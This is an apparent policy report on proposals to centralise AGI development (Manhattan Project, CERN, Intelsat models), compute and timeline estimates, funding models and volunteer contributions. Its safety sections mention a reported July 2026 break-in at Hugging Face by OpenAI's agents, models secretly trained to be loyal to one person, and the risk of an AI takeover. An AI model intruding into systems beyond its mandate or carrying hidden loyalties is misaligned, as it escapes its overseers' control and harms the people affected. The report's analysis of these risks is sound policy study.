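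## Should there be a single national or international project?

Researchers settled on the transformer by watching one another's results. Since 2024, several people have proposed that governments decide who builds human-level AI, either by funding one large programme or by forbidding others to compete with it. They named their proposals after famous projects, but the names don't reliably indicate what each proposal would merge.

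### What each proposal would merge

The first of 32 recommendations in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or beat human abilities in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest minds at every task, which is a much higher standard than matching people. Congress would give the executive branch money and authority for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give the project a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders before others. The Commission did not say how much money the project should receive.

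The original Manhattan Project put its scientists and factories under one army command, although companies such as DuPont built and ran much of it. The Commission's version would keep the AI companies separate. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could each hold a contract and keep competing.

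Others wanted a large American effort for different reasons or in a different form. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer the Apollo programme as a model because it involved the whole of society, while the Manhattan Project had a narrow focus. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) bases its case for deeper government involvement on espionage. It says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, a claim outsiders can't easily check.

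A "CERN for AI" would be European or international. Twelve European countries founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in the 1950s because none of them could afford large accelerators alone. CERN does no military work, publishes its results, and doesn't stop anyone from building another accelerator. It also pools equipment more than ideas. Two teams built rival detectors for its largest collider, and each announced in 2012 that it had found the Higgs boson.

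People use the name "CERN for AI" for quite different things, including a laboratory that does only safety research and a set of computers for scientists to share. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published one of the more detailed versions, priced at more than €30 billion over the first three years. Its laboratory would develop advanced models itself, so it could hardly publish everything the way CERN does.

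The most exclusive proposal is "Intelsat for AGI", from *An international project to develop AGI* by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Intelsat was the consortium that a group of governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, with the United States holding a majority at first. The AGI version would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Several matter because they make chips or the equipment chip factories need. Other countries, including China, could buy in later.

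The consortium would hire one or more companies to do the building, and its members would agree not to train any model above 10^27 FLOP without its permission. The largest known run of 2025 used about half that, so competitors could still train models with about twice as much compute. But algorithms improve, so the best models trained under a fixed limit would get more capable every year. The proposal therefore lets the consortium change the limit, and requires checks that models trained outside the consortium can't do much AI research on their own.

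| Proposal | Who would pay | What it would pool | What competitors could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "Manhattan Project" (the Commission) | US government, no sum given | Public contracts and priority for supplies | Anything |
| CERN for AI | European or other governments, over €30 billion in one version | Computers, staff and results | Anything |
| Intelsat for AGI | Member countries and investors | The largest training runs | Train models up to 10^27 FLOP, or larger with permission |
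| One Western project | Governments, possibly with companies | All the leading laboratories | Nothing, within the West |

The last row is the case that researchers usually analyse when they ask what full centralisation would do.

### How much computing could a national project buy?

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, published by Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what a merged American project could train by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start the project, consolidate private computing, and spend the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme had. At its peak, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP in a year, which would be $122 billion today. Apollo cost about 0.8%, or $244 billion.

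The estimate assumes three years of spending at the Apollo level of $244 billion a year, with 80% going on hardware. Because a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the hardware bought over the three years would be worth 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × $244 billion, or about $780 billion, at first-year prices. An H100 chip delivers 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar, so this hardware could perform 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second. If the project runs its chips for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, and uses less precise arithmetic that doubles the speed, it performs about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

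Berg and Ho checked their estimate against Nvidia's sales. If American spending on AI chips followed its trend, it would average about $230 billion a year and buy the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They estimate that a 100-day run on those chips would use around 3 × 10^29 FLOP. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed and used less precise arithmetic, as in their other calculation, the total would be about 1.8 × 10^29. Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29, which was 500 times the largest run known when they wrote and about 10,000 times GPT-4's.

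Berg and Ho estimate that such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7. The largest AI data centre in September 2026 had less than one gigawatt. Power plants of more than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, but Berg and Ho point out that companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could direct that power to the project under the Defense Production Act, and the plants might cost only about $8 billion. The 7.4-gigawatt estimate assumes that the chips are 40% busy. If the project had to supply every chip at full power, it would presumably need about 18 gigawatts, which would probably be much harder to supply.

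Berg and Ho think the run would come about two years ahead of schedule, but the merger itself would account for only about one of those years. Two years is a factor of 16 if compute grows fourfold a year, and they estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five. Epoch AI's later chip counts give a slightly smaller figure. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents between them and OpenAI had 1.74 million, so a merger would have produced a project with 3.5 times OpenAI's chips, worth about 11 months of growth. The rest of the gain depends on faster construction and on devoting more of the chips to a single run.

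Berg and Ho give several reasons why the estimate could be too high. A war over Taiwan might prompt a national project, but it could also cut off much of the chip supply. A sudden government order would push up prices. Engineers also normally do smaller runs before a very large one to find out what breaks. If the project reached 500 times the old size in four steps, each with a 100-day run and two months to study the results, it would take about 21 months even if the chips arrived on time. Nobody had started such a project by December 2026, so the end-of-2027 date can effectively no longer be met, though the method would still work with a later date.

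### Would one project be faster?

A bigger training run would not necessarily bring human-level AI sooner, because laboratories use most of their research computing for experiments. A merger would also help with experiments by ending some duplication. If five equal laboratories merged, the combined laboratory would have five times the staff and computers of each original one, so neither would become a bottleneck. In Jones's model, research would then be 5^λ times as fast, which is 2.2 times if λ is 0.5 and 1.4 times if λ is 0.2.

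If each laboratory would have needed six years on its own, the merged one would need 2.7 years if λ is 0.5 and 4.3 years if it is 0.2. Clearances, contracts and moving thousands of people could easily take 18 months, which would reduce the time saved to about 22 months in the first case and two months in the second. Both estimates of the time saved are probably too high, because laboratories already learn a good deal from one another.

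Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh these gains against the drawbacks in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025), which they call a rough research note. They expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less inventive. It might also provoke China into trying to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. They don't claim to know whether these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of pooled compute.

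The loss of invention under a single project is the hardest effect to estimate. A field with several independent teams has some protection against a bad design, and large public programmes were slow to abandon bad ones. The Manhattan Project is a partial counterexample. Its managers paid for several ways of enriching uranium, and for plutonium as well, because they didn't know which would work. But physicists already understood the chain reaction they were trying to produce. The director of an AGI project would have to choose between approaches whose supporters disagree about what intelligence requires, and the cost of one enormous training run would be a strong reason to back a single approach.

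People who want a national project to beat China should therefore expect a gain of about a year if it goes well, and possibly none. Others want a single project because it could go slower.

### Would it be safer?

Laboratories that fear losing to a competitor have a reason to skimp on safety testing. A single Western project would reduce that pressure, though Hadshar and Davidson think it might do so by less than people expect. Teams inside one organisation also compete. If there were several companies, governments could regulate them to stop them from cutting corners, and rivals sometimes raise one another's safety standards by looking for faults in each other's systems or publishing safety research to seem more responsible.

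China's response probably matters more. Suppose American laboratories are a year ahead, and merging them would bring their AGI forward by 11 months. If China changes nothing, the lead grows to 23 months, and the Americans can spend much of it on testing. If China merges its own projects and gains as much, the lead stays at a year, but both countries reach AGI 11 months sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. If the American project also loses six months to reorganisation, its lead shrinks to six months.

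Speeding up to gain time for a later pause only works if somebody then pauses. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that politicians would find it harder to pause if they had justified the project as a way to beat China. The Commission's programme would have this difficulty, since its stated purpose is to race.

Forethought's Intelsat proposal gives the ability to slow down as a main reason for having one project. Even a short monopoly would let the developer pause for a few months at a time once AI systems begin to speed up AI research. On this view, extra time is most valuable just after AI can do research, because many artificial researchers could then work on safety. They would not have to be perfectly trustworthy if they were only about as able as people and the project could control or pay them. Someone who reasons this way need not object to a bureaucratic project, because committees and supermajority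 votes, though a disadvantage in a race, could be useful if the work is going too fast.

This is probably the best argument for centralising, but the pause can't safely last longer than the project's lead over whoever stays outside. Governments could also impose a pause without a merger. Hadshar and Davidson mention requiring companies to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. They admit that regulation might fail, since good rules are hard to write in a field this new, and a monopoly has the advantage that only one organisation has to obey. The researcher who wrote the Intelsat proposal has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

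Security is another reason to want one project, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model. If five laboratories each had an independent 10% chance of having their best model stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, more money to protect them, and the government's best security people. But it would also be a much more attractive target, and it might employ more people in more buildings than the separate laboratories combined, any of whom could give a thief access.

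Although the Manhattan Project was secret, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its plutonium bomb design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project would do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill to keep trying and would want them even more.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang oppose a national race altogether. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the training-data company Scale AI at the time. They argue that a country close to building AI far beyond human ability would threaten its rivals with domination if it kept control of the system and catastrophe if it lost control. The rivals would therefore act before it succeeded. They could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks or, in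 the extreme, bomb its data centres. The three call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, a Manhattan Project for AI could not be kept secret, because satellites can see large data centres. They recommend that the United States deter rival bids for dominance, keep advanced chips and weights away from terrorists, and make more of its own chips.

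This objection is strongest against the version that Berg and Ho costed, because a single site drawing 7.4 gigawatts would be a very easy target. It is less clear who would attack, or when. There is no agreement on which training run would justify a strike, a company's run looks much like a government's from above, and bombing a data centre would not destroy the algorithms. A private laboratory about to build a superintelligence would presumably alarm China as much as an official one, so the argument counts more against racing than against merging projects. The Intelsat proposal tries to include some of this vulnerability deliberately, with its members' consent, by putting half of the data centres outside the United States and giving the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches.

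### Who would control it?

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any one company does now, and there would be no competitors with the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing. It would not have to sell its best models to compete, so most people would have only weaker ones. It would also be close to the government, because a president can pay much more attention to one project than to five.

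Hadshar and Davidson think that, at worst, a small group could use the systems to seize power and keep it. Somebody might train the models to be secretly loyal to one person, and a single project would have fewer independent experts to notice. A good charter could reduce these risks. For example, the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, publish what its systems can do, and accept a ban on political lobbying. But a monopoly would not fail if it stopped selling its products, as a company with competitors would, so it would sell them only as long as it respected the charter. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that explains what would make such a project follow its rules once it had become very powerful.

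An international project is meant to help here, because each country would insist on protection from the others. Under the voting rules in Intelsat for AGI, the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to take ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which company builds the system and when to release a model, would need two-thirds. The other eight founders would hold 15% between them, so the United States would need the support of all eight, or some votes from later members, to reach two-thirds. The other countries could not reach it without the United States.

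However, the draft treaty lets companies buy some of the remaining 23% of shares, and their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all 23% and the count left out their shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could take major decisions by itself. Forethought's summary of the plan includes a rule that would prevent this, requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, as well. The draft treaty omits that rule. Though the proposal acknowledges that its details are probably wrong, the example shows how much can depend on a single clause.

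A handful of companies already control the leading systems, so keeping AI out of government hands would not spread power evenly. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize those companies without paying their owners, whom he regards as oligarchs with a dangerous weapon that is becoming part of the security state. Adam Thierer opposes government control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership. Nationalising the companies would give their systems to officials who already command the police and the army. This might still be an improvement if courts and voters could restrain those officials, but it would be much worse if they couldn't.

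### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against it

Hadshar and Davidson's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their best guess is that it would be bad on balance, because it would greatly concentrate power and bring little benefit. They expect China to speed up and try harder to steal the weights, which would cancel much of the gains in safety and lead time. They also think governments could regulate several projects and help secure them.

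They list ways they could be wrong. China may lack the chips to respond. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China's chipmakers were probably many years behind, although he had an interest in saying so. Regulating several companies may be unrealistic, or it may be possible to secure one project but not five.

They also put the risk of losing control of AI to misaligned systems at under 10%, lower than many people do, and this affects whether a single project looks worthwhile. Suppose that a single project would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth and raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 4% to 7%. (These figures are invented, and adding the two risks assumes the outcomes are equally bad.) If the takeover risk starts at 5%, it falls to 4%, and the total risk rises from 9% to 11%. If it starts at 40%, it falls to 32%, and the total drops from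 44% to 39%. People who agree about the effects of a single project could therefore disagree about whether to have one because their estimates of the initial takeover risk differ.

Others say the debate is pointless because there will be only one project anyway. Training may become too expensive for more than one project, or the leading laboratory may automate its research and leave everyone behind. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a second company can still make a profit if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of building it. To keep the leader from getting too far ahead, they suggest requiring it to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra chips. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, those rivals would be about 11 months behind.

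They think a good version of either arrangement would be much better than a bad version of the other. One compromise would be a central project that does only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then has to share models close to its best with several companies.

### What governments had done by the end of 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that around 2026 or 2027 frightened officials in Washington would be asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He was right that people would become more worried. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter urging the industry to slow down, according to an opinion column, Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). But the government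 didn't take over the work, and in September President Trump and the heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord.

The companies promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee to supervise those teams is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead. None of these steps moves staff, chips or models from one company to another.

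The closest thing to a shared American programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 with a comparison to the Manhattan Project. It uses AI for scientific research and isn't an attempt to build AGI. Townhall reports that leading developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing to it, about what Anthropic alone spent on compute every 22 days in the third quarter of 2026. Congress has not set up the programme that the Commission asked for, and some members want the opposite. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

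When the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories" in February 2025, she compared the plan to a CERN for AI. Each site would have about 100,000 advanced chips. Even if each chip did the work of three H100s, one site would have about a sixth of the computing power that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The sites would serve many companies and researchers, who would continue to build their own models. In a smaller project, OpenEuroLLM, about twenty universities, companies and computing centres are building open language models together, but their budget of under €40 million is too small for them to compete at the frontier.

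China hasn't merged its developers either. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others receive state support but compete with one another. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes China's release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them. The committee wants an American alternative at a similar price. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that open models need less computing to use well, so Chinese factories can adopt them widely and collect industrial data that American companies lack. If China's advantage will come from this adoption and data, a race to a single enormous training run would do little to counter it.

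The joint efforts are only talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the US and China agreed in September on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". After Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military operation that uses AI, but VOA found no mention of this in the written statements. Trump said that they also favoured minimal safeguards and had not gone into definitions, according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian account of the interview. In the same week he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which makes an international consortium with a veto over American training runs unlikely while he is in office. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition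 between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Four days before he spoke, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

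## How does the source of money shape what gets built?

Since no government has taken over the work, anyone who wants to build human-level AI still has to persuade someone to fund it. Funders differ in what they want to see before they pay, and some will wait much longer than others.

| Source of money | What the payer wants to see | How soon | Where the work tends to go | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
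| Contracts | A tool that solves the customer's problem | Months | Parts that customers can use | Novamente |
| Public research grants | A plan, then the results it promised | One to three years | Projects that fit the grant period | OpenCog in Hong Kong |
| Private patrons | Whatever convinces one person | No fixed date | The patron's own interests | OpenCog's donors |
| Token sales | A promising story, then good news | Before the sale, then constantly | Uses for the token | SingularityNET |
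| Venture capital | The prospect of a very large business | By the next round of funding | Methods that improve quickly | OpenAI from 2019 |
| Product revenue | Something worth paying for now | Every month | Whatever customers use most | OpenAI from 2020 |

### What customers will pay for

After Webmind closed in 2001, Goertzel's next company, Novamente, relied largely on contracts for funding. Its staff built applications for customers and improved the AGI software where a job needed it. So, by his account, customers' needs had largely determined which 40% of his design had been built by 2010.

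Suppose a customer wants to find patterns in genetic data. The team can justify spending that customer's money on a learning algorithm, but not on the part of the design that gives a system its goals. After ten such contracts, the learning algorithm is excellent but the goal system still doesn't exist. If Goertzel is right that intelligence appears only when the parts work together, ten years of contract work could leave him with little progress toward human-level AI. Contracts would do much less harm to a design whose parts are useful separately.

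Peter Voss thinks commercial pressure affects anyone who sells AI. Faggella's *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22?* quotes him as saying that hard-coding human knowledge into a system is "always quicker and cheaper" than making it general, so companies drift towards narrow products. Voss therefore separated his research from his commercial work. After selling his first software company and studying intelligence for ten years, he started Adaptive AI, which automates companies' phone lines, and used its success to fund a research company, AGI Innovations. This protects the researchers from customers' demands, but limits their budget to what the call-automation business can spare.

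Voss was describing systems that people build largely by hand, where adding rules for another customer takes little work and developing a general method takes a lot. Language models have partly reversed this. A laboratory can train one model and sell it to programmers, lawyers and students, so a more general model now brings in more revenue. Customers still influence which abilities laboratories develop first. A company that earns a lot from programmers will probably train its models to write code before it trains them to run a household.

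### Grants and patrons

The Hong Kong government's grant to OpenCog required matching funds, part of which came from Jeffrey Epstein. Matching gives officials some assurance that someone else believes in the project. But researchers then have to persuade two funders, and a small donor can decide whether the public money arrives.

Grants of this kind were too short for Goertzel's plan to build a toddler-level AI, which needed 33 people for five years. In late 2010 he expected enough money to pay a handful of people for two years to build an application with OpenCog. Two years is long enough to finish an application and report on it, but a team that had built only part of a mind by then couldn't show that the part worked.

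Patrons can be more patient, but they can also change their minds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute sponsored several OpenCog researchers and engineers in 2008 and later stopped. Its leaders came to think that nobody should build human-level AI before working out how to make it safe, while Goertzel thought their theoretical work on safety was probably a dead end. Epstein kept giving for much longer, but his gifts averaged only about $21,000 a year, too little to employ one programmer.

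Unorthodox AI now has more patronage. Goertzel, in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, points to the Astera Institute, a private foundation that has committed more than $1 billion to an AGI research programme under Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious. In June 2026 the Sentient Foundation (2026) announced $42 million for open-source AGI. Researchers can apply for grants without giving up any ownership, and start-ups can apply for investment. Applicants must show that at least one essential part of their project is open and contributes to its value and adoption. That rule favours software that people already use over designs still on paper.

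### Thirty-six million dollars in a minute

In December 2017 Goertzel raised money from funders who asked for very little evidence. SingularityNET, his planned marketplace for AI services, sold digital tokens that people would use to pay for those services. According to a press release reproduced by FinSMEs (2017), the sale raised $36 million in about 60 seconds, out of $361 million of demand, with a cap on each person's contribution. According to finews.asia, it took 66 seconds and about 20,000 people wanted to take part. Buyers had seen months of publicity, but a minute was too short to assess a cognitive architecture. In *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, Goertzel attributed the sale's success to six months of work on public relations, fundraising, token design and legal documents, and was pleased to have "significant funding" at last.

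The sale raised more than the $25 million he had wanted in 2010. At $5 million a year, the proceeds would have paid for his team of 33 for about seven years. But SingularityNET had promised its buyers a marketplace, so only part of the money can have gone to AGI research. Companies linked to SingularityNET later created more tokens. City A.M.'s *SingularityDAO Launchpad’s debut project NuNet closes $2m sale in 90 seconds* describes how a sister company sold a computing project's token to holders of the existing tokens.

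In 2024 SingularityNET merged its token with those of two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, to form the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)*, a guide for cryptocurrency investors, puts the joint token at about $0.20 in June 2026, 94% below its peak of $3.45 in March 2024. A member that sold ten million tokens to pay its staff would have raised $34.5 million at the peak and about $2 million in June 2026.

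Ocean Protocol left the alliance in October 2025 and accused its partners of draining the market with large sales. The alliance replied that the departure would not affect its core technology, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. The two sides are still in court in New York. Token holders have little claim on what the alliance builds. Blockworks' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Token Transparency Filing* found no public source that gives them a direct right to the alliance's revenue or treasury.

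Token funding seems to have steered the work towards products that need a token. The ASI Alliance's 2026 products include a consumer assistant, rented computing and a new blockchain. Datawallet notes that the token's price has jumped whenever there was official news about a long-delayed change to its name, which has nothing to do with research. But some AGI software has also come out of it, since the alliance released the early version of Hyperon.

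### OpenAI's change of structure

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit that would not need to earn a return and would encourage its researchers to publish. Backers including Elon Musk and Peter Thiel pledged $1 billion. OpenAI later said that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, which together is roughly a seventh of the pledge.

In the same account, OpenAI said its leaders realised in early 2017 that AGI would need vast amounts of computing. They expected this to cost billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a non-profit could raise. OpenAI published this in March 2024, while Musk was suing it for abandoning its mission, so it had an interest in presenting the change as unavoidable. But its spending since then has far exceeded what donors have given to AI research.

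In 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the non-profit's control and limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said it needed the capital for computers and hiring. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

By December 2024 OpenAI needed much more money, and it said that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. It planned to let the company run itself, with the non-profit as a shareholder, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and removed its limits on investors' returns. The non-profit received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's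 board, while Microsoft received about 27%.

The non-profit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and its stated mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It gives money to programmes that include curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, while the company develops the technology.

Goertzel saw OpenAI's 2019 arrangement as a commercial company attached to a non-profit with "no money and no teeth". He is no longer right about the money, because the non-profit's quarter of OpenAI was worth about $130 billion on paper in 2025. He has a better case that the non-profit lacks power. When its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff, many of whom held a financial stake in the company, threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

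The money's effect on OpenAI's research is harder to judge. By OpenAI's own account, its founders first became convinced that AGI needed enormous computers, then changed the organization's structure to pay for them. The clearest change is that outsiders can see less of the research. OpenAI left GPT-4's size and training method out of its 2023 report on the model, citing competition as well as safety. Commercial laboratories may also soon have owners who want quick results. Anthropic was due to list its shares on 19 November 2026, according to the commentator Zvi in *AI #195*, and American listed companies have to publish results every three months.

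### The demonstration that needs the money

In 2010 Goertzel said that he had spoken to quite a few people rich enough to fund his whole plan, and that many were interested but not confident enough to pay. An AI professor at a local university, if asked, would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. His book on the design was 900 pages long, and his conference papers were too short to judge it by. He concluded that he needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration as startling as the satellite that made Americans take space flight seriously in 1957, but he needed funding to build it.

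A funder who has seen no such demonstration may be right to refuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $25 million project has a 1% chance of success and that success is worth $1 billion. The expected return is $10 million, so paying for the whole project loses $15 million on average. Now suppose there is a $1 million trial that a sound design always passes and an unsound one passes a tenth of the time. About 11% of such projects pass, and those have about a 9% chance of success, which easily justifies spending the $25 million. Paying for the trial first, and for the project only if the design passes, gains about $6 million on average.

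Such a trial is hard to devise for Goertzel's design because he expects no major results until all the parts are in place. OpenAI's method was much easier to test. It trained its first GPT model in 2018 on eight graphics cards for a month. At $2 an hour per card, the computing would cost less than $12,000, not counting salaries and failed experiments. The model did well enough to justify a larger one in 2019, and GPT-3 in 2020 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as the 2019 model. OpenAI could show investors a better result at each step before asking for more money.

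ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was the Sputnik moment that Goertzel had wanted, and analysts estimated that it had 100 million users within two months. But it was built on a large language model, and in January 2023 Goertzel judged it to be "perhaps just a teensy bit" of progress towards human-level AGI. Most demonstrations since then have also come from large language models. In September 2026 the heads of Nvidia and OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society, which belongs to the research community that Goertzel helped to found, points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or test.

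ChatGPT helped the unorthodox projects a little, because funders are now much less likely to hear that human-level AI is centuries away. However, a virtual toddler that could hold a conversation would have astonished people in 2010, while today they would compare it with a free chatbot. Funders' greater optimism has probably helped language models more than their rivals.

Investors sometimes fund a company before it has a product. Fortune (2025) reported that Pluralis Research, which wants many small groups to train AI together over a blockchain, raised $7.6 million without one. The investors received shares and a right to any tokens the company later issues. Nous Research raised $90 million in October 2026 to sell its Hermes agent to businesses, a sum its chief executive called modest by current standards (Dina, 2026, *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses*). In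 both cases investors could recognise the kind of product they were paying for. They would find it harder to price a reasoning system that does little until its last component works.

### Goertzel's new network

Goertzel's latest answer is OpenBGI, where BGI stands for Beneficial General Intelligence. A foundation would hold the open-source code and what he calls irrevocable control over the mission, and a separate company would earn money through joint ventures in areas such as medicine and robotics. In 2026 he appealed for investors willing to accept terms that "respect the mission", without naming a sum, and for experienced executives, researchers outside the mainstream, and people who had run businesses in regulated industries. He thought human-level AGI might be only 12 to 18 months away, though it could easily take three or four years.

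He tells investors that governments and regulated companies will want AI that they can inspect and that no single board can redirect. He also argues that progress from making language models bigger has flattened, because ten times the computing gives only about twice the improvement on benchmarks. Astra's results a few months later count against at least his general point that the approach is running out. It scored 62.7% on a test that puts a system into unfamiliar environments without instructions, though outsiders can't tell how much of that came from scale.

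OpenBGI's structure resembles the OpenAI arrangement that Goertzel criticises, with a non-profit controlling a company that needs outside capital. Open code is a real difference, because others could continue developing it if the company abandoned its purpose. But Goertzel doesn't explain in his appeal what legal mechanism would make the foundation's control irrevocable, and a large investor would have a strong incentive to negotiate over that control.

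### Short of money or short of results?

Goertzel says unorthodox projects produced little because they were underfunded, while a sceptic says the weak results came first and discouraged funders. Most of the history fits either explanation, because both predict underfunded projects with weak results.

The useful cases are projects that got money without much regard to results. SingularityNET raised money this way through a token sale, and it didn't produce a toddler-level AI. This is weak evidence against Goertzel's design, because he also had to build a marketplace, but it makes lack of funding a less complete excuse. Webmind and Cyc also suggest that funding wasn't the only problem, though Webmind had weak computers.

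Some good ideas have produced results with very little money. The neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 trained for about a week on two gaming graphics cards, which suggests that a sound method will often produce some results at small scale. But neural networks had little money and few striking results for much of the previous two decades, when computers were too slow, so a sceptic in 1995 would have wrongly concluded that the method was unsound.

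A funder could create better evidence by choosing at random among proposals that pass a basic check, as New Zealand's Health Research Council does for some of its grants, and comparing the funded projects with the ones that lost the draw. For AGI, final success is too rare to measure this way. If each project had a 1% chance, a funder could back a hundred and still have a 37% chance of seeing no success. The comparison would have to use earlier signs of progress, and the rival schools would need to agree on what those are.

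Hyperon allows a cheaper test. Goertzel claims that its algorithms achieve more together than separately. A team could run the whole system on a set of tasks, remove one algorithm at a time, and repeat the tests with twice the computing. If he is right, removing any algorithm should worsen the results, and the combined system should improve more with the extra computing than its parts do. Five people at his 2010 rate would cost $650,000 for a year. He could still attribute a bad result to missing parts.

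Astera's billion dollars should provide a stronger test of whether money was the obstacle. It is forty times what Goertzel asked for in 2010, and it is going to researchers who doubt that scaling language models is enough. If they get striking results that small teams with similar ideas could not, it will be much more plausible that those teams lacked only money.

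## What can volunteer communities contribute?

Volunteers give their work before a project has results to show, so a team that can't convince a funder may still be able to recruit them. Tens of thousands of volunteers have helped build AI systems since 2000. How much they achieved depended largely on what the organisers asked them for.

A job is easy to divide among strangers if each piece is small, people can do a piece without understanding the whole project, and checking a piece takes much less work than doing it.

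| What people give | Smallest useful piece | How others check it | Does it divide among strangers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | One sentence | Other volunteers agree or disagree | Very easily |
| Training data | One written answer, or one batch of web links | Ratings or an automatic filter | Easily |
| Computing time | One independent task, such as a game of chess | Repeat a sample of the tasks | Easily, unless the machines must constantly exchange results |
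| Code | A change that fits the rest of the program | Somebody who knows the program reads it | Only if the parts have clear boundaries |
| Research | An idea and the experiments to test it | Experts argue about it | Hardly at all |

### A million things everybody knows

In 1999 Marvin Minsky and his student Push Singh started Open Mind Common Sense at MIT, and a year later they opened a website where anyone could type in common knowledge. According to *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002), contributors needed no training because they wrote plain English instead of the formal logic that Cyc's paid staff used. By 2016, when the project ended, more than 15,000 people had entered over a million English statements, or about 67 each. At half a minute per statement, the collection would have taken about four person-years of unpaid work.

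*ConceptNet 3* (Havasi, Speer and Alonso) describes how the project collected and checked the statements. Some people wrote whatever they liked, while others filled in the blanks in a frame such as "… can be used to …", for example with "a pen" and "write". Software then matched each sentence against a list of patterns and turned it into a link between two concepts. It ignored word order and word endings, so different phrasings of an idea counted as one concept.

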